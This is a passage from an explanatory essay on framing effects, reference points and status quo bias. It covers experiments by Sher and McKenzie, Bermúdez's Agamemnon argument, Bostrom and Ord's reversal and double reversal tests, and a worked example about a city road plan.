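| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Some households may have adapted to their service, for example by buying a generator. But people show the same tendency in imaginary choices. In another experiment, participants decided how to invest an inheritance. They were much more likely to choose an investment if the great-uncle who left them the money had already put a large part of it there, even though they were told that the costs of switching were insignificant.

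Baillon and colleagues point out that reference dependence is compatible with expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, as long as the reference point stays fixed. Someone who always measures money from £100 gives £150 the same value every time, so the reference point is just part of that person's tastes.

A reference point becomes a problem when it changes with the wording, as it does in the disease problem, according to prospect theory. A person can then choose differently even though the outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

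### What a choice of words reveals

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that description invariance requires the descriptions to be *information equivalent* as well, meaning that listeners can't infer anything relevant to their choice from which one the speaker uses.

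People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. One experiment tested whether listeners pick up on this. Each participant was given two clear cups, one full of water and one empty, and asked to pour water from one into the other, then put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Although both cups held the same amount after pouring, participants were more likely to choose the one that had been full if they were asked for a half-empty cup than if they were asked for a half-full one.

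Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks. In an earlier experiment, people playing research supervisors gave a team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. When Sher and McKenzie asked other participants to describe a team's record to a manager, the participants were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was strong. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

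McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment showing that such inferences can produce a framing effect on their own. People rated a basketball player more highly if they read that he "made 40%" of his shots than if they read that he "missed 60%". A second group estimated a typical player's record, and guessed a lower success rate after reading "made" than after reading "missed". A third group read both halves of the player's record and a guess from one person in the second group. They rated the player more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made", even though they hadn't seen the one-sided wording themselves.

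In a related experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect. They probably knew what a typical player achieves, so they learned little from the wording. The same people showed the usual framing effect when they judged a medical treatment. For readers without such knowledge, the wording partly makes up for a missing baseline. In the laboratory the wording is a false clue because researchers assign it at random, but participants who don't know that are drawing a reasonable conclusion.

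This explanation works well for descriptions of a single thing, such as a treatment, a team or a package of beef. It doesn't yet explain the disease problem, where both options are worded in the same way. Someone would have to show why a speaker who talks about lives saved is hinting that the *sure* option is better, and McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has shown this.

A speaker's hints also can't explain reference dependence in animals. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) describes an experiment in which 14 starlings learned to expect either 1 or 7 food pellets, then chose between a certain 4 pellets and an even chance of 2 or 6. The same options were gains for birds expecting 1 pellet and losses for those expecting 7, and this affected the birds' choices much as it affects people's. Researchers have reported similar results with apes, monkeys and rats, though some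 doubt that the starlings were comparing gains and losses. The animals were not necessarily making an error, since past meals may help predict future ones.

Daniel Kahneman claimed that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues found little support for this. In one experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". Participants then saw the descriptions side by side and could change their answers, but only 15% did. Those who had shown the effect considered it slightly reasonable on average, and reading arguments for and against description invariance hardly changed their view. People can be wrong about whether they have made a mistake, so these results don't settle whether the effect is an error, but they weaken one common argument for description invariance.

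### When neither option is better

When someone's choice changes with the wording, we can conclude that one choice was worse only if the person's values rank the options. McKenzie and colleagues argue that many people's values are too vague or conflicting to do so. Suppose a council thinks that preventing a death is worth somewhere between £2 million and £3 million. A safer junction that costs £2.5 million for each death prevented is neither clearly worth building nor clearly a waste. Lowering the cost to £2.4 million wouldn't settle the question, as it would if the options were exactly tied. If the council approves the junction after reading one leaflet but would have rejected it after reading a differently worded one, neither decision conflicts with its values. But rejecting a junction that costs £1 million for each death prevented would be a mistake however the leaflet was worded.

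Two acceptable decisions can be bad in combination. If one leaflet leads the council to reject a junction that would prevent a death for £2.4 million, and another leads it to approve a junction that would prevent a death for £2.6 million, the council has paid £200,000 more than necessary. McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can cause such errors, but doubt that they often do outside the laboratory. These errors seem likely in a council that makes hundreds of similar decisions. Vague values also give power to whoever writes the leaflets, because the wording can decide every case between £2 million and £3 million.

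The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even when people know that both descriptions fit the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, yet he knows following the goddess's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez thinks people see some reasons only under a particular description, and that someone facing a complicated choice should respond to all of them. On his view, people have preferences about outcomes as described, so Agamemnon isn't contradicting himself.

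Fisher (2022) replies in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* that Agamemnon knows the two descriptions refer to one outcome, so it is hard to insist that his preferences concern only the descriptions. This seems right about the final decision, because he will either kill his daughter or not, and preferring the act under one description doesn't tell him which to do. Bermúdez has a better case about the thinking that comes before the decision, because someone who considers a choice under several descriptions may notice reasons that a single description hides. But a rational person also has to weigh those reasons coherently, as Guala (2022) argues in *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations*.

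In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie sympathise with Bermúdez but explain such cases as unresolved conflicts between values. Agamemnon has one ranking as a father and another as a commander, and none of his beliefs determine how to combine them. This explains why he is torn without requiring him to treat one killing as two outcomes.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo. Bostrom and Ord use the term only for irrational preferences. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) uses it for justified ones too, and argues that some status quo bias is justified. Bostrom and Ord propose a test for anyone who objects to changing a quantity that could go up or down.

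1. Suppose you think that increasing the quantity would make things worse overall.
2. Ask yourself whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
3. If so, you believe that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it, which mathematicians call a local optimum.
4. Explain why. If you can't, you have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Most quantities could take many values, and usually only a few of those are local optima. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them, so anyone who thinks it is should give a reason.

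Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Some opponents worry that cleverer people would become bored more easily or invent more destructive weapons. If those dangers outweigh the benefits of more intelligence, one might expect a small decrease to improve matters, but hardly any opponents would support one. Unless they can explain why the present level is best, their view fails the test.

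Bostrom and Ord make a similar complaint about the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried about much longer lives but said it wouldn't favour shorter ones. A person can also pass the test by accepting the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over their children, and he seems to think that parents already have too much.

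Transition costs can justify keeping the status quo even if something else would have been better from the start. Suppose adopting metric units would cost the United States $50 billion and save $500 million a year. Recovering the cost would take 100 years, so keeping the old units would be reasonable. Similar costs would give a metric country a reason to stay metric. The two countries' preferences depend on where they start, but neither is irrational.

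Nebel suggests testing whether transition costs are the real reason someone objects to a change by imagining the change without them. Someone who still objects must have another reason or a bias. For example, a genie might offer to switch British traffic from the left side of the road to the right, reversing every sign and giving every driver the memories they need, so that the change would cause no additional accidents. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left.

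### The double reversal test

Weighing every drawback of a transition against a permanent benefit is hard, and status quo bias can affect that judgement too. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test, in which we imagine a threat to the present level. The table shows this test applied to intelligence and to their example of making everybody four inches taller.

| Question | Intelligence | Average height |
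|---|---|---|
| Would an increase be bad? | Opponents say yes | Yes, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit present heights |
| Would a decrease be bad? | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Something threatens to lower the level. Should people offset the fall? | Yes. If poison in the water damages brains, gene therapy should make up for it | Yes, perhaps with growth hormone |
| Years later, the threat disappears and the level is about to rise. Should people prevent the rise? | No. Nobody would add poison to the water | Perhaps, by stopping the hormone |
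| What follows? | There is a strong case for enhancement even without the poison | Keeping the present height is reasonable |

Once the poison disappears, the therapy leaves people more intelligent than they were at the start. That is also the result of giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer children in both cases, so the cost of adapting them can't explain why someone would welcome one increase and oppose the other. With height, the transition costs still count at the last step and may justify stopping the rise. (Bostrom and Ord say that the height example isn't realistic, because populations usually grow taller when they eat better.)

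The double test separates the present level of intelligence from the level expected if no one acts. People protect the present level when they offset the poison. When they later let intelligence rise, they accept the level that follows from doing nothing. Someone who only wanted to keep intelligence at its present level would have to favour poisoning the water again.

### Objections to the tests

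Sometimes there is a reason for the present value. Doctors may have chosen a drug's standard dose after trying larger and smaller ones, so it wouldn't be surprising if both were worse. Evolution can tune a quantity in a similar way, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the average size of the human heart relative to the body may be close to the best. They don't think this holds for intelligence, because modern life makes different demands from life in the Stone Age and food for a larger brain is now easy to get. Evolution also favours traits that help people leave descendants, and those traits don't always help people live well.

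Some quantities have a best value by definition. For a society that cares about equality, average welfare is one such value, because moving a person away from it in either direction makes the society less equal. The tests are also less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

People may know that the present level isn't ideal and still fear the consequences of changing it. Bostrom and Ord reply that unexpected results can also be good, and that uncertainty favours the status quo only if expected losses exceed expected gains. Their reply is correct about averages, but it depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely. A cautious person might reasonably want to try a small or reversible change first.

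Both tests compare only consequences. Someone who thinks treating an injury is morally different from altering a healthy person can support the gene therapy, refuse to poison the water again and still oppose enhancement. Bostrom and Ord accept that their tests can't settle such objections. The disagreement about inaction baselines for artificial agents is also mainly about whether doing nothing deserves special treatment.

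Nebel's defence of the status quo starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, for example, Job loses his children and later has ten more. However wonderful the new children are, he has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. If present ways of life are valuable in themselves, raising or lowering human intelligence might destroy something worth keeping, and that would answer the reversal test.

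This is a good reason not to treat people, works of art or traditions as interchangeable, but a less convincing argument against enhancement. Letting the poison disappear would also disrupt existing ways of life, yet that hardly seems a good enough reason to keep poisoning the water. Nebel claims only that we have some reason to preserve things, which other reasons may outweigh.

### Telling the cases apart

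A baseline can be part of what matters. Suppose the city's road plan turns a quiet street into a busy one. Families who bought homes there for the quiet lose something that families on an always-busy street don't, even if both streets end up with the same traffic. More information doesn't remove this difference, so the engineers should report these losses alongside the 60 deaths a year.

A baseline can also be evidence about what matters. A resident who hears only that the plan means "20 fewer deaths than today" may wonder why the city didn't compare the plan with doing nothing, as it might have if that comparison also showed lives saved. The resident can reasonably treat the wording as a warning, but the warning stops being useful once the city publishes its no-action projection of 55.

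A baseline can sway a judgement even when it adds no information and marks no real loss. For example, a resident who has all the figures and would lose nothing by the change may still support or oppose the plan depending on which leaflet they read. If the resident cares only about reducing deaths, backing the plan is a mistake. If they also value shorter journeys but haven't decided how much, neither answer is necessarily wrong, but whoever wrote the leaflet has in effect made the choice for them. The resident could avoid this by reading both leaflets and deciding how much the shorter journeys are worth before voting.
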